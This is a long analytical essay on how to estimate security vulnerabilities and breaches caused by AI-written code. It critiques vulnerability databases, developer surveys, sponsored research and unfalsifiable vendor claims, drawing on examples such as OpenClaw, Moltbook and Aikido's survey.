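Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-caused vulnerabilities in open-source software is five to ten times what the team detects, or roughly 400 to 700. The estimate is based on projects like OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer. In March 2026, OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories. Zhao believes AI wrote much of its code, but the developers had removed most signs of AI authorship, so the team could confirm only about 20 AI-caused vulnerabilities.

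If AI caused all 300 flaws in OpenClaw, the team found one in 15 of them. It is unclear how far this rate applies to other projects. The other 54 of the 74 published cases came from projects where the marks survived. If the team missed nothing in any project except OpenClaw, the true total would be 300 + 54 = 354, or 4.8 times the published count. If it missed 14 of every 15 cases everywhere, the total would be 1,110, or 15 times the published count. Five to ten times is a reasonable guess between these extremes, but nobody has measured it.

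Other evidence suggests that marks miss a lot of AI use. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a dataset of 205 repositories whose developers had logged their sessions with AI coding tools. In 117 of them (57 percent), no commit counted as AI-authored. The developers may have kept nothing from some of those sessions, so the figure can't be converted directly into a number of missed flaws.

Georgia Tech plans to recognise AI-written code by its style, which would remove the need for signatures. Horikawa and colleagues tested this approach by hiding the signatures and training detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. In the real mix of commits, where about 6 percent came from agents, at most 33 percent of the commits the detectors flagged were known to be an agent's. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some commits counted as human probably contained unsigned AI work. The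 detectors relied mostly on long commit messages and large changes, and much less on the code itself.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, applied a style detector to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They concluded that some types of weakness were overrepresented in the code it labelled as AI-written. As examples of human code, they used files from 2008 to 2010, which no language model could have written. But programming habits have changed since then, so the detector may partly have learned to tell old code from new, and might label a modern programmer's work as AI-written. Until someone tests such a detector on recent code of known origin, it is safer to keep the cases it finds separate from those explicitly marked as AI-written.

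### More searching finds more flaws

The number of recorded vulnerabilities depends on how many exist and how hard people look for them. If a program contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws and searchers find 5 percent of them one year and 10 percent of the rest the next, the annual count nearly doubles, from 50 to 95, although nobody has changed the code.

This happened on a large scale in 2026. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). CVE.ICU, a public counter, showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Even after raising its forecast earlier in the year, an international association of security teams had expected only about 66,000 for 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

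VulnCheck's explanation is that researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). Even if AI helped find the flaws, it didn't necessarily write the code that contains them.

Microsoft's monthly security updates support the explanation. According to Cisco Talos researchers cited in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), Microsoft averaged about 100 vulnerabilities a month before June. The September update contained 975 and the October update 1,415. The company and outside researchers must have been finding flaws that were already there, because Microsoft's products can't have become 14 times less secure over one summer.

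AI-assisted searching may not explain all of the long-term growth. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a model to monthly CVE counts since 2017 and found that growth had already sped up in October 2022. VulnCheck could credit only 442 of 2026's CVEs to Anthropic, whose Glasswing programme uses AI to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. The company's claim about the majority therefore depends on vulnerabilities found by many other researchers, which are harder to count.

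The surge also distorts any estimate of AI's share of the flaws. Suppose a database has 1,000 advisories, 20 of them for flaws that AI wrote. Researchers then use AI to search old software and add another 1,000 advisories for flaws that people made years ago. The AI-written share falls from 2 to 1 percent, but AI-written code is no safer than before. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI tools have worked through the old code. If that happens, the share could rise again without AI-written code becoming any less safe.

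Extra attention to AI-built projects increases the number of vulnerabilities reported in them. OpenClaw had 629 advisories in GitHub's database by September 2026, more than any other project in Segal and colleagues' study. Five of the ten most recent cases on Georgia Tech's March page were from OpenClaw. OpenClaw may be unusually insecure, but it is also famous, and many researchers want to test it.

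### What a constant exploited share means

Cornelißen reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of vulnerabilities, and that this share has stayed stable. If the share was the same in both years, the number of exploited vulnerabilities roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222.

Other sources disagree on whether it did. Talos compared a 105 percent rise in published vulnerabilities with a 37 percent rise in additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. On those figures, the exploited share fell by a third (1.37 / 2.05 = 0.67). *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that exploitations grew by almost 100 percent in Google's figures, which are closer to VulnCheck's.

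These organisations may be using different lists, periods and standards of proof. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws published in November, so the figures for 2026 will probably rise. These figures don't show how dangerous AI-written code is, because the exploited share includes flaws in code written by people as well as by AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a separate AI rate from VulnCheck, but that rate is for flaws that AI discovered, rather than flaws in code that AI wrote.

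Zhao told Georgia Tech, "The vulnerabilities we found lead to breaches." The tracker doesn't record breaches, so it can't support that claim. At VulnCheck's average exploitation rate, attackers would have exploited about one of the 78 cases.

### An old warning about vulnerability statistics

Security researchers have known about these problems for a long time. Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin, who helped run a rival vulnerability database, catalogued them in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), a talk at the Black Hat security conference. They argued that most published vulnerability statistics ignored how the databases had collected their entries, and they described four kinds of bias. All four affect counts of AI-caused flaws:

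| Bias | How it distorts a count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Researchers choose which products to examine | OpenClaw has 629 advisories, while most projects with any have one |
| Publication | Companies, researchers and databases choose what to disclose | A business repairs its own website and tells nobody |
| Abstraction | Databases differ in how many entries they give to related flaws | One CVE covers a fault found in 170 applications |
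| Measurement | People misjudge a flaw's severity, cause or details | A person called Devin becomes an AI agent |

The 170 applications were built on Lovable, an app-building platform. In May 2025, Matt Palmer, a developer at the competing company Replit, disclosed that many Lovable applications had inadequate database access rules, which let strangers read other people's data. A scan of 1,645 Lovable applications had found the problem in 170, or about 10 percent. The CVE list has a single entry for the problem, CVE-2025-48757, which Lovable disputes on the grounds that customers are responsible for protecting their own applications' data.

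Georgia Tech's method would be hard to apply to a case like this because no public commit fixed all the affected applications. Its count excludes closed-source software in general, where many companies use AI.

### Grading the evidence that AI was involved

News reports of incidents often give even less evidence about authorship than a commit mark does. Readers can judge a claim that AI wrote the faulty code by asking who is making the claim, whether that person could know, and whether anyone with access to the facts disagrees.

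The security flaw in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is well documented. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that AI had built the site and that he hadn't written any of the code. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could read and change the site's database without permission. It held about 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Wiz reported the problem to Schlicht, who fixed it within hours. Wiz published the technical details on 2 February.

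Here the person who made the site attributed the code to AI, and Wiz, an independent team, demonstrated the flaw on the live service. This is strong evidence that a serious flaw from an AI tool reached the public, but weaker evidence that AI was the only cause, since a person decided to launch the site without a security review. Wiz also showed that an attacker could have taken the data, but not that one did.

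**Amazon, March 2026 (disputed).** Amazon's shopping site failed for several hours on 5 March 2026. Five days later, the *Financial Times* reported that an internal briefing note had listed changes made with generative AI among the factors behind a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. It said the engineer in that case had followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal document.

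Both sides had inside information, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the records of the changes. Amazon also sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the answer. Even if the newspaper's account is entirely correct, the failure was an outage that stopped customers from placing orders, and nobody has shown that an outsider gained access to their data. It should be counted as a reliability problem, not an AI security failure.

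Tea is an app where women share warnings about men they have dated. On 25 July 2025, the company confirmed that intruders had obtained about 72,000 images, including 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted for verification. People on social media quickly blamed vibe coding for the breach, without supporting evidence.

The company's statement doesn't mention AI. It says the images were in an old storage system and belonged to people who had joined before February 2024. The term "vibe coding" first appeared a year after that. AI could still have written some of the code, because developers had been using GitHub Copilot since 2021. But nobody who had seen the code said AI had written it, so the incident shouldn't appear in a list of AI-caused breaches unless new evidence emerges.

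The same caution applies to products that companies are known to build with AI. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a few months after its lead developer had said that the tool now wrote all of his contributions to it. *VibeGuard* notes that "No line of application code was wrong", because the fault was in the settings that determine which files go into a release. The developer's remark doesn't establish whether a person or AI wrote those settings.

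### Why a list of cases can't give a rate

A single well-documented incident, such as Moltbook, is enough to prove that flaws in AI-written code reach deployed software. Georgia Tech's cases show that this has happened in many projects and with several tools, which would hold even if some of the 78 attributions were mistaken. Detailed cases can also show what mistake caused a flaw, such as a database left open or an access list that failed when it was empty, so developers can check their own programs for it.

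A list of known cases can't show how often AI-written code causes vulnerabilities, because it leaves out AI-written programs that had no flaws and those whose flaws nobody found. Seventy-eight known cases could be about 8 percent of 1,000 AI-caused vulnerabilities or less than 0.1 percent of 100,000. Researchers try to fill this gap by surveying managers about breaches, including unpublished ones. A standard field for code authorship in incident reports would make the known cases easier to interpret.

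Researchers who examine a defined group of applications get very different numbers. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) used AI agents to audit the code of one such group and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0 percent of the deployed applications. That percentage is limited by the study's sample and detection method, but its denominator includes applications with no reported incident. Georgia Tech's 0.17 percent is a share of advisories, which all describe flaws that somebody had already found.

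## Reading surveys of developers and security managers

A company that keeps a breach out of public databases may still admit to it in a confidential survey. Surveys can therefore cover harm that vulnerability lists miss, but only if respondents know what happened. To report that AI-written code caused a breach, they have to know which code failed and whether AI wrote it.

### "One in five breaches"

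The news articles *One in five security breaches now thought to be caused by AI-written code* (TechRadar) and *AI-generated code is now the cause of one-in-five breaches* (ITPro) both describe a survey of 450 people for Aikido, a company that sells security software.

Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* includes a survey question about vulnerabilities from AI-generated code. Forty-nine percent of respondents reported a minor issue, 20 percent reported a serious incident, another 20 percent weren't aware of any problem, and 11 percent answered no.

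So the 20 percent is a share of respondents, about 90 people. AI's share of breaches is a different quantity, and it depends on how many breaches there were in total. Suppose the 450 respondents' organisations had 1,800 serious breaches between them, and 90 of the organisations had one breach each that AI-written code caused. AI would then be behind 5 percent of the breaches. (The 1,800 is invented, because the survey didn't count breaches.)

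Some of the confusion started with Aikido's full report (2025), which gives the result as one in five organisations but also states that "1 in 5 incidents escalated into serious breaches". In Aikido's figures, 69 percent of respondents had some kind of problem and 20 percent had a serious one, so the problem was serious for 29 percent (20/69) of those who had one.

ITPro attributed the 20 percent figure to chief information security officers (CISOs), who made up only a third of the sample. It also said all 69 percent had found "serious vulnerabilities", although most had reported a minor issue.

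The article then gave regional rates for serious incidents from AI-related flaws, 43 percent in the US and 20 percent in Europe. Those can't average 20 percent unless hardly any Americans took part. They do fit a more general question in the survey, which covered the previous year and asked about any "security incident or 'near miss' related to a software vulnerability", without mentioning AI. Respondents put AI's share of production code at 21 percent in Europe, 29 percent in the US and 24 percent overall, which implies that about three in eight were American. With that mix, the overall rate of serious incidents would be

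0.375 × 43 + 0.625 × 20 = 28.6 percent,

and Aikido reports that more than a quarter of respondents had a material incident of any kind.

The answers to the two questions are also hard to reconcile. If "serious" and "material" meant the same thing to respondents and both answers covered the same period, AI-written code caused a serious incident at about 70 percent (20 / 28.6) of the organisations that had one. Yet the same people thought AI wrote only 24 percent of their code. They probably used "serious" loosely, had different periods in mind or guessed at the cause, though AI-written code could be that much worse.

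### What the respondents could know

Sapio Research, a market research firm, questioned 150 developers, 150 CISOs or their equivalents and 150 application security engineers in Europe and the US. If they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 20 percent who reported a serious incident would run from about 16 to 24 percent. But no real workforce has equal numbers in each of these jobs, so the overall percentage depends partly on how many people were surveyed from each. In a made-up example, if 30 percent of the CISOs and 15 percent of everyone else had reported a serious incident, the total would be 20 percent. With the same rates, the total would be close to 15 percent in a sample with the usual large majority of developers.

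To answer "yes" correctly, a respondent must know that a serious incident happened, that a particular piece of code caused it and that AI wrote that code. A developer may never hear about a breach that the lawyers handled, and the CISO, who will hear about it, may not know who wrote the faulty line. Even with a project's full public history, Georgia Tech needed five steps to connect a flaw to an AI tool, and some of its attributions may be wrong.

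*AI Coding Assistants and the New Security Challenge* (2026), by the security company Salt Security, lists "Where is AI-generated code being used?" among the questions that security teams currently can't answer. People who don't know where AI-written code is can't reliably say whether it caused a breach.

A larger survey shows how much answers can vary with a person's job. Censuswide, another market research firm, questioned 2,350 CISOs, application security managers and developers in 14 countries for the security company Checkmarx. *Just Launched*, Checkmarx's blog post on the results, reports that 11 percent of CISOs, 8 percent of developers and 1 percent of application security managers said their organisation had been free of breaches in the past year. With about 780 people in each group, chance alone would almost never produce the 10-point gap between CISOs and application security managers.

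Checkmarx concludes that these people "can't agree on what's happening inside their own organizations". That would follow if all three had come from the same companies. Otherwise, the security managers may work at companies that have more breaches, or that notice more of them. A better test would be to ask three people at each company the same question and count how often they agree.

The overall rates also depend heavily on who takes part. Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) reports that 93 percent of organisations had a recent breach tied to their own applications. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or attack of any kind.

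The government samples businesses at random and includes small ones, while Checkmarx's respondents work at organisations with application security staff. Both rates could therefore be accurate for their own populations. The government warns that its figure may be too low, because it covers only breaches that organisations noticed and were willing to report.

### How a few mistakes can swamp a rare event

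Suppose that 1 percent of firms have had a breach caused by AI-written code, and that 2 percent of the other firms report one by mistake. Among 1,000 firms, the survey will collect 10 correct reports and about 20 mistaken ones:

0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0298, or about 3 percent.

If 1 percent of firms have had the problem a survey asks about, and another 2 percent report it by mistake, the survey will give a rate of about 3 percent. That is three times the true rate, and two out of three reports are wrong. A static analyser's false alarms distort results in the same way. A bigger sample doesn't help, because surveying 100,000 firms would also give about 3 percent, with a narrower and more misleading confidence interval.

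Firms that deny real breaches can't offset these false reports. Even if every affected firm denied its breach, the result would fall by only one point. The false reports also hide change over time. If the true rate doubled to 2 percent, the survey result would rise only from 3 to 4 percent.

Aikido's 20 percent is too high for a 2 percent error rate to explain. If the true figure were 5 percent, about 16 percent of the unaffected respondents would have to have wrongly reported a serious incident. Few people would invent an incident, but many might count an embarrassing bug as serious, or blame AI because the team had been using it. The result is reasonable evidence that a substantial minority of these practitioners believe AI-written code has caused them serious problems.

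People with something to report may also be more willing to take part. For example, a survey might go to 1,000 firms, 20 of which have had such a breach. If half of those 20 reply but only a tenth of the other 980 do, the researchers receive 108 replies, 10 of them from affected firms. They would report a rate of 9.3 percent instead of 2 percent, even if every reply was truthful.

### One false answer worth $10 billion

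Surveys that ask about money are more fragile still. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined estimates of what cybercrime costs the public. A typical survey questions a sample, averages the losses they report and multiplies by the population. With 1,000 respondents and a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds

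$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

to the national estimate.

Exaggerations and understatements don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who lost $500 can understate it by at most $500 but overstate it by any amount. The paper's title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do. The two averages should be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, and most of the difference comes from a few men who claim a great many partners.

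Real losses are also very uneven. If 2 percent of 1,000 respondents are victims, the estimate depends on 20 people's answers. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if losses are as concentrated as wealth is in the US, about half of the total will come from one of those 20. They recommend discarding any estimate published without the median or another measure of concentration, since an average far above the median suggests that a few answers dominate.

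This has happened in official statistics. In a 2006 survey of identity theft with almost 5,000 respondents, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rejected two people's answers as unreliable, which would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate. The FTC's published estimates were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, which suggests a steep fall and then a recovery. With the two rejected answers, the 2006 estimate would have been $52.9 billion, and the estimates would not have shown a fall.

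Florêncio and Herley conclude that "no faith whatever can be placed" in surveys of cybercrime losses. Aikido's question about incidents avoids the most serious problem with those surveys, because each respondent counts once, however bad the incident was. But the problem would return if someone multiplied Aikido's 20 percent by an average cost per breach to estimate what AI-written code costs the economy.

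### Costing cybercrime one category at a time

In 2011, a report by Detica, part of the defence company BAE, put the annual cost of cybercrime to the UK at £27 billion. It estimated that companies bore £21 billion of that, largely through espionage and the theft of business secrets. Many experts and journalists disbelieved the report, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of researchers what could be known.

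*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, published by Anderson, Barton and colleagues in 2012, divided cybercrime into types, such as card fraud and fake antivirus software, and counted criminals' income, victims' direct losses, indirect losses and spending on defence separately. A single figure for the cost of spam would hide how much these amounts differ. One group of criminals earned about $2.7 million from a network that sent a third of the world's spam, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam.

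For each type, they looked for the records closest to the event. The payment industry reported £135 million in online card fraud for 2010, which they treated as a lower bound because shops and customers bear some losses that banks never record. When they had only a weak source, they used it cautiously and labelled the result. They based their estimate of the cost of cleaning infected computers on an American consumer survey whose reliability they called "highly questionable", and marked the resulting UK figure of $500 million as highly uncertain.

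Anderson and colleagues left a grand total out of their main table because they judged some entries so rough that a sum would be "entirely misleading" once people quoted it without the caveats. A similar account of AI-written code would list flaws caught in review, flaws found in running programs and actual break-ins separately, with a source for each and a rating of that source's quality.

The researchers suspected in 2012 that about half of property crime had moved online, and their follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), reports that several surveys of victims had since established this. Fraud is common, and people usually know when they have lost money, so these surveys avoided two of the main problems with asking about AI-caused breaches.

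### What surveys measure well

Surveys are most reliable when they ask people about their own habits, rules and opinions. A developer knows whether she used an AI assistant this week, and a security manager knows whether the company has a written policy on these tools.

Most of the questions in Salt Security's survey, also conducted by Censuswide, were of this kind. Of 100 IT security leaders in the UK and US, 67 percent said AI coding assistants were widely adopted among their developers, and 38 percent said they relied mainly on manual review of AI-written code. Even with a random sample of 100, the margin of error on the 38 percent would be about 10 points either way, which is small enough to show that manual review is common.

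The sample in Salt Security's *New Research Reveals 9 in 10 Security Leaders Concerned About AI-Generated Code* (2026) is too small to support its comparisons by company size. Salt Security reports that organisations with more than 500 employees were "significantly more likely" to report certain concerns. If the sample divided evenly by size, the two halves would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points on a concern that about 30 percent of respondents share for the difference to be statistically significant. Salt Security should publish the size of each group and the differences between them.

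Respondents can easily report their opinions, but their answers are sensitive to wording. Salt Security's 90 percent includes everyone who identified at least one concern. In StackHawk's *The 2026 State of AI-Era AppSec*, 53 percent of respondents rated AI coding assistants as a moderate or significant security risk, including 18 percent who chose "significant". A writer could therefore use these surveys to support either "nearly everyone is worried" or "fewer than one in five see a major risk", and neither figure measures how secure the code is.

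Adoption questions are also unreliable when they ask for a quantity that nobody has measured. Aikido's respondents said AI wrote 24 percent of their production code, while in March 2026 Checkmarx's respondents said 49 percent. Some of the difference may be real growth, but few companies keep the records needed to calculate either number.

Comparisons between two answers from the same person are also hard to interpret. Checkmarx grouped organisations by how much of their production code was AI-generated. The proportion that shipped code with known vulnerabilities rose from 14 percent in the group with the least AI code to 47 percent in the group with the most. Checkmarx also says that 75 percent of all organisations knowingly ship vulnerable code, but groups with rates between 14 and 47 percent cannot average 75 percent. The grouped figures must use a stricter definition, perhaps counting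 only organisations that often ship vulnerable code.

The upward trend could mean that AI code overwhelms the people who fix flaws. Heavy deadline pressure might also lead companies both to use more AI and to ship more known flaws. Some respondents may choose high answers throughout, which would help explain why organisations that called themselves "highly mature" in security also reported the most AI code and the highest rate of shipping vulnerable code. Checkmarx treats this pattern as a paradox about confidence.

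### A breach question people could answer

A better survey would send one questionnaire to each organisation, addressed to whoever keeps its incident log. It would fix the dates, define a breach and let people say that they don't know:

1. Between 1 January and 31 December 2026, how many times did someone gain access to your data or systems without permission? Count only events in your incident log. If you can't see the log, please stop here.
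2. In how many of these did an investigation identify a flaw in your organisation's own code that the intruder used?
3. For how many of those flaws do you have evidence that an AI tool wrote the faulty lines? For how many do you have evidence that a person wrote them without AI? How many are unknown?
4. What was the evidence in each case: a mark in the project's history, the AI tool's own logs, the developer's account, or something else?

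Suppose, using invented numbers, that the replies cover 400 breaches, and investigators traced 150 of them to the organisations' own code. AI wrote the faulty lines in 30 of those cases, people wrote them in 50, and nobody knows who wrote them in the other 70. AI's share of the 150 is then somewhere between 20 percent, if people wrote all the unknown lines, and 67 percent, if AI did. The range is this wide because so many cases have no record of who wrote the code.

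The researchers would also need to check some of the answers. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2024* (2024) followed its telephone interviews with an online questionnaire to check people's answers about the frequency and cost of breaches. For AI-written code, researchers could ask a random sample of respondents, including some who reported no AI-caused breach, for a redacted incident report, and use the errors they find to correct the total.

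## Taking account of who paid for the research

Many of the best-known figures on AI-written code come from companies that sell tools for checking code. A funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach results that suit the sponsor. Medical researchers have measured this effect in drug studies, where it is large enough to matter and hard to detect from a study's methods.

### What medicine has measured

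The main evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. It combined 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would.

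Standard quality checks didn't explain the gap, so a reader who graded only the methods would have missed it. The sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random or following them up, and they were better at concealing who had received which treatment.

Part of the gap could arise because companies fund trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that they do, but that sponsorship still made a difference when trials compared the same psychiatric drugs. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that others funded. Across all the drugs, a manufacturer's sponsorship made its product look 49 percent more effective.

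The effect can be much larger when authors summarise other people's studies. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with tobacco industry links were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. That figure is an odds ratio. Of the 31 reviews by linked authors, 29 (94 percent) concluded that it was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent), so linked authors were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The odds were 29 to 2 for linked authors and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94, which is close to the published 88.

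Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a later account of this work, reports that industry affiliation was the only factor associated with a review's verdict. The review's quality and whether it had passed peer review made no difference. Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review, so the two results don't come from entirely separate teams.

Food research shows a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Of these, 35 tested the effect of a drink directly. None of the 16 funded by industry alone had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, the chance of all seven being in the second group would be less than 1 in 100.

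### How a sponsor can shape a result

A sponsor can influence a study without falsifying anything, first of all by choosing the question. From 1989 to 1993, a research centre founded by tobacco companies spent $11.2 million on peer-reviewed projects, and 70 percent of them studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Bero argues that this gave the industry good publicity and drew attention away from smoking. Veracode tests AI-generated code for four weaknesses that its own scanner detects accurately. These don't include failures to check a user's permissions, which scanners often miss.

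The choice of comparison matters too. Oostrom found that drug companies tended to test their products against weaker alternatives. Someone could make AI look safe by comparing its code with beginners' code, or dangerous by comparing it with code that experienced programmers wrote and their colleagues had already reviewed.

Sponsors can also interfere with the analysis. Tobacco companies paid for a study of Japanese couples to cast doubt on earlier evidence about passive smoking, and an industry law firm managed it. One of the Japanese researchers, who had kept the original data, later showed that the published analysis had left some of it out, which changed the conclusion.

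Selective publication accounted for most of the effect that Oostrom measured, and the effect was smaller among trials that researchers had registered in advance. Selective publication can make an effect appear large even when every comparison is done honestly. Suppose AI has no effect on security, and a company makes ten independent comparisons, each with a typical error of 15 percent. The highest of the ten results will show, on average, 23 percent more flaws in AI-written code. A company that sells a coding model could instead publish the lowest, which will show, on average, 23 percent fewer.

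The summary of a sound result can still be misleading. In the Cochrane review, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83). In its July 2026 press release, Veracode similarly took an estimate for teams that use AI coding tools and applied it to all code. Readers of a sponsored study should therefore look at its results before its conclusions.

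### Who gains from which answer

Companies that sell scanners and review tools gain if customers think AI-written code is risky, while companies that sell coding models gain if customers think it is safe. In drug research, by contrast, the sponsor nearly always wants the product to look good.

Veracode's July 2026 report relied on the company's own scanner and ends with the question "Looking to protect yourself from the risks of AI-generated code?" and a button for booking a demonstration. The test could still be accurate, but Veracode sells that scanner as a remedy for the problem it was measuring.

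GitHub has the opposite interest. In November 2024 it published a randomised trial of its own product, in which 202 experienced developers wrote part of a web server, about half of them with Copilot. GitHub reported that the Copilot group's code passed all the tests more often and that reviewers rated it slightly higher for qualities such as readability. Dan Cîmpianu, a software developer, objected that the task was routine and that similar tasks appear many times in models' training data. He also pointed out that GitHub's count of "errors" included poor coding style but excluded faults that stopped the program working. The trial didn't measure security, so it isn't evidence that Copilot's code is safe, regardless of who paid for it.

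People's commercial interests can change, so a record of researchers' interests should include dates. In November, Apiiro (2025) announced that Thomas Dohmke, who had run GitHub while it turned Copilot into a mass-market product, had become an adviser. Apiiro sells protection against the risks of AI-written code, and it said in the announcement that companies were shipping "4x more code" while AI introduced "10x more risk". Its earlier research had counted security findings, which are not the same as risk. Dohmke's move doesn't make either company's claims false.

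Some companies can benefit both from evidence that AI writes safe code and from evidence that human-written code has many security flaws. Anthropic, for example, sells a coding agent and also runs a programme that uses AI to find flaws in other people's software. Rivals have interests too. The database problem in Lovable's applications was real, even though the developer who disclosed it worked for Replit, a competitor.

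Academics aren't necessarily neutral. They may own shares in a security company, have founded one, or depend on grants that are easier to win when the problem is alarming. The American Cancer Society and a Californian programme on tobacco-related disease paid for Bero's work, and both had reasons to welcome findings against the tobacco industry. But courts forced the industry to release internal documents, and these support much of Bero's account.

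### Comparing security companies' reports with other data

Two studies have checked whether security companies' reports match other evidence. Both concern cyberattacks, not flaws in code, but the companies have similar reasons to emphasise the danger of each.

*The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) examined 24 reports on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops responding. The reports came from 22 companies that sell protection against these attacks, and most covered 2022. Even the most detailed reports didn't clearly explain how the company identified an attack. Some highlighted figures that made the threat look worse, and a rise of 500 percent could represent a small number of attacks.

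Most of the companies reported an overall increase in attacks, but F5 reported a 9.7 percent fall and Arelion a "dramatic" reduction. Netscout reported 17 percent fewer attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers. These companies published results that did nothing to increase demand for their products.

Hiesgen and colleagues compared ten sets of measurements from 2019 to 2023, some held by companies and some by universities. For attacks sent directly to the target, the trend was upward in the data from both university sources, Netscout and an internet exchange, but slightly downward in the data from Akamai, which, like Netscout, sells protection. For bounced attacks, two university systems using the same general method showed opposite trends in 2023. Funding therefore doesn't explain much of the disagreement, which came from differences in where each organisation took its measurements.

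The comparison also showed that outsiders miss a lot, since the four university systems together observed only 23 percent of the targets in a sample of Netscout's data and 33 percent of those in Akamai's. Three of the paper's 17 authors worked for Netscout and one for Akamai. Their involvement gave the companies a say in a paper that criticised their industry, but it was also how the researchers got the data.

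Companies also choose which threats to write about. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 629 reports by security companies and 71 by independent research centres, published from 2009 to 2018. They expected companies to neglect attacks on campaigners, journalists and charities, who can't afford expensive protection. Only 82 of the company reports (13 percent) discussed such attacks, and 22 made them the main subject.

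Those percentages alone don't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits these groups. APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, provides a rough benchmark. Two investigations counted its targets and found that 21 and 36 percent belonged to civil society. If the main subjects of the 57 company reports on APT28 had matched those shares, 12 to 21 reports would have been mainly about civil society, but only two were.

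Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the independent centres have the opposite bias, since they set out to study threats to civil society. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, one of those centres. But the 36 percent figure came from SecureWorks, a security company, so the evidence for a gap doesn't depend only on Citizen Lab.

Similar selection in research on code would make some flaws look more important than they are. A company that can detect SQL injection will publish figures on it, but there will be fewer reports on flaws that no product detects well, however much damage those flaws do.

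### Claims that nothing could disprove

Some security claims are hard to check, whoever makes them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that breaking into a system shows it is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. For the same reason, a prediction that a system will be attacked can't be proved wrong unless it includes a deadline.

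The same problem affects claims that a precaution is necessary. Suppose an expert says that every safe password must have more than 40 characters. Refuting this would take a shorter password that nobody will ever guess. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim, because someone may guess it tomorrow. Herley writes that "once we go wrong we stay wrong", because new attacks can add to the list of necessary precautions but no experience can remove one.

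A company that says AI-written code is unsafe without its scanner is hard to prove wrong. If a customer goes five years without a breach, the company can reply that the breach hasn't happened yet or that nobody noticed it. A company that says its model writes secure code is easier to prove wrong, because one successful attack is enough.

Herley works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the paper appeared five years before Copilot. Its argument rests on logic, so readers can check each step without trusting Herley.

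The argument doesn't apply to measured rates. Someone could disprove Veracode's 56 percent pass rate by running the same tasks and getting a different result. Its forecast in the same report is harder to disprove. Veracode wrote that cross-site scripting and log injection "will remain a floor" until models can trace data across several files. It gave no date or score, and if results improved, the company could say that models had learned to trace data. A testable version would be "no model will pass more than half of the cross-site scripting tasks within a year". GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60 percent the following month, which would have refuted it.

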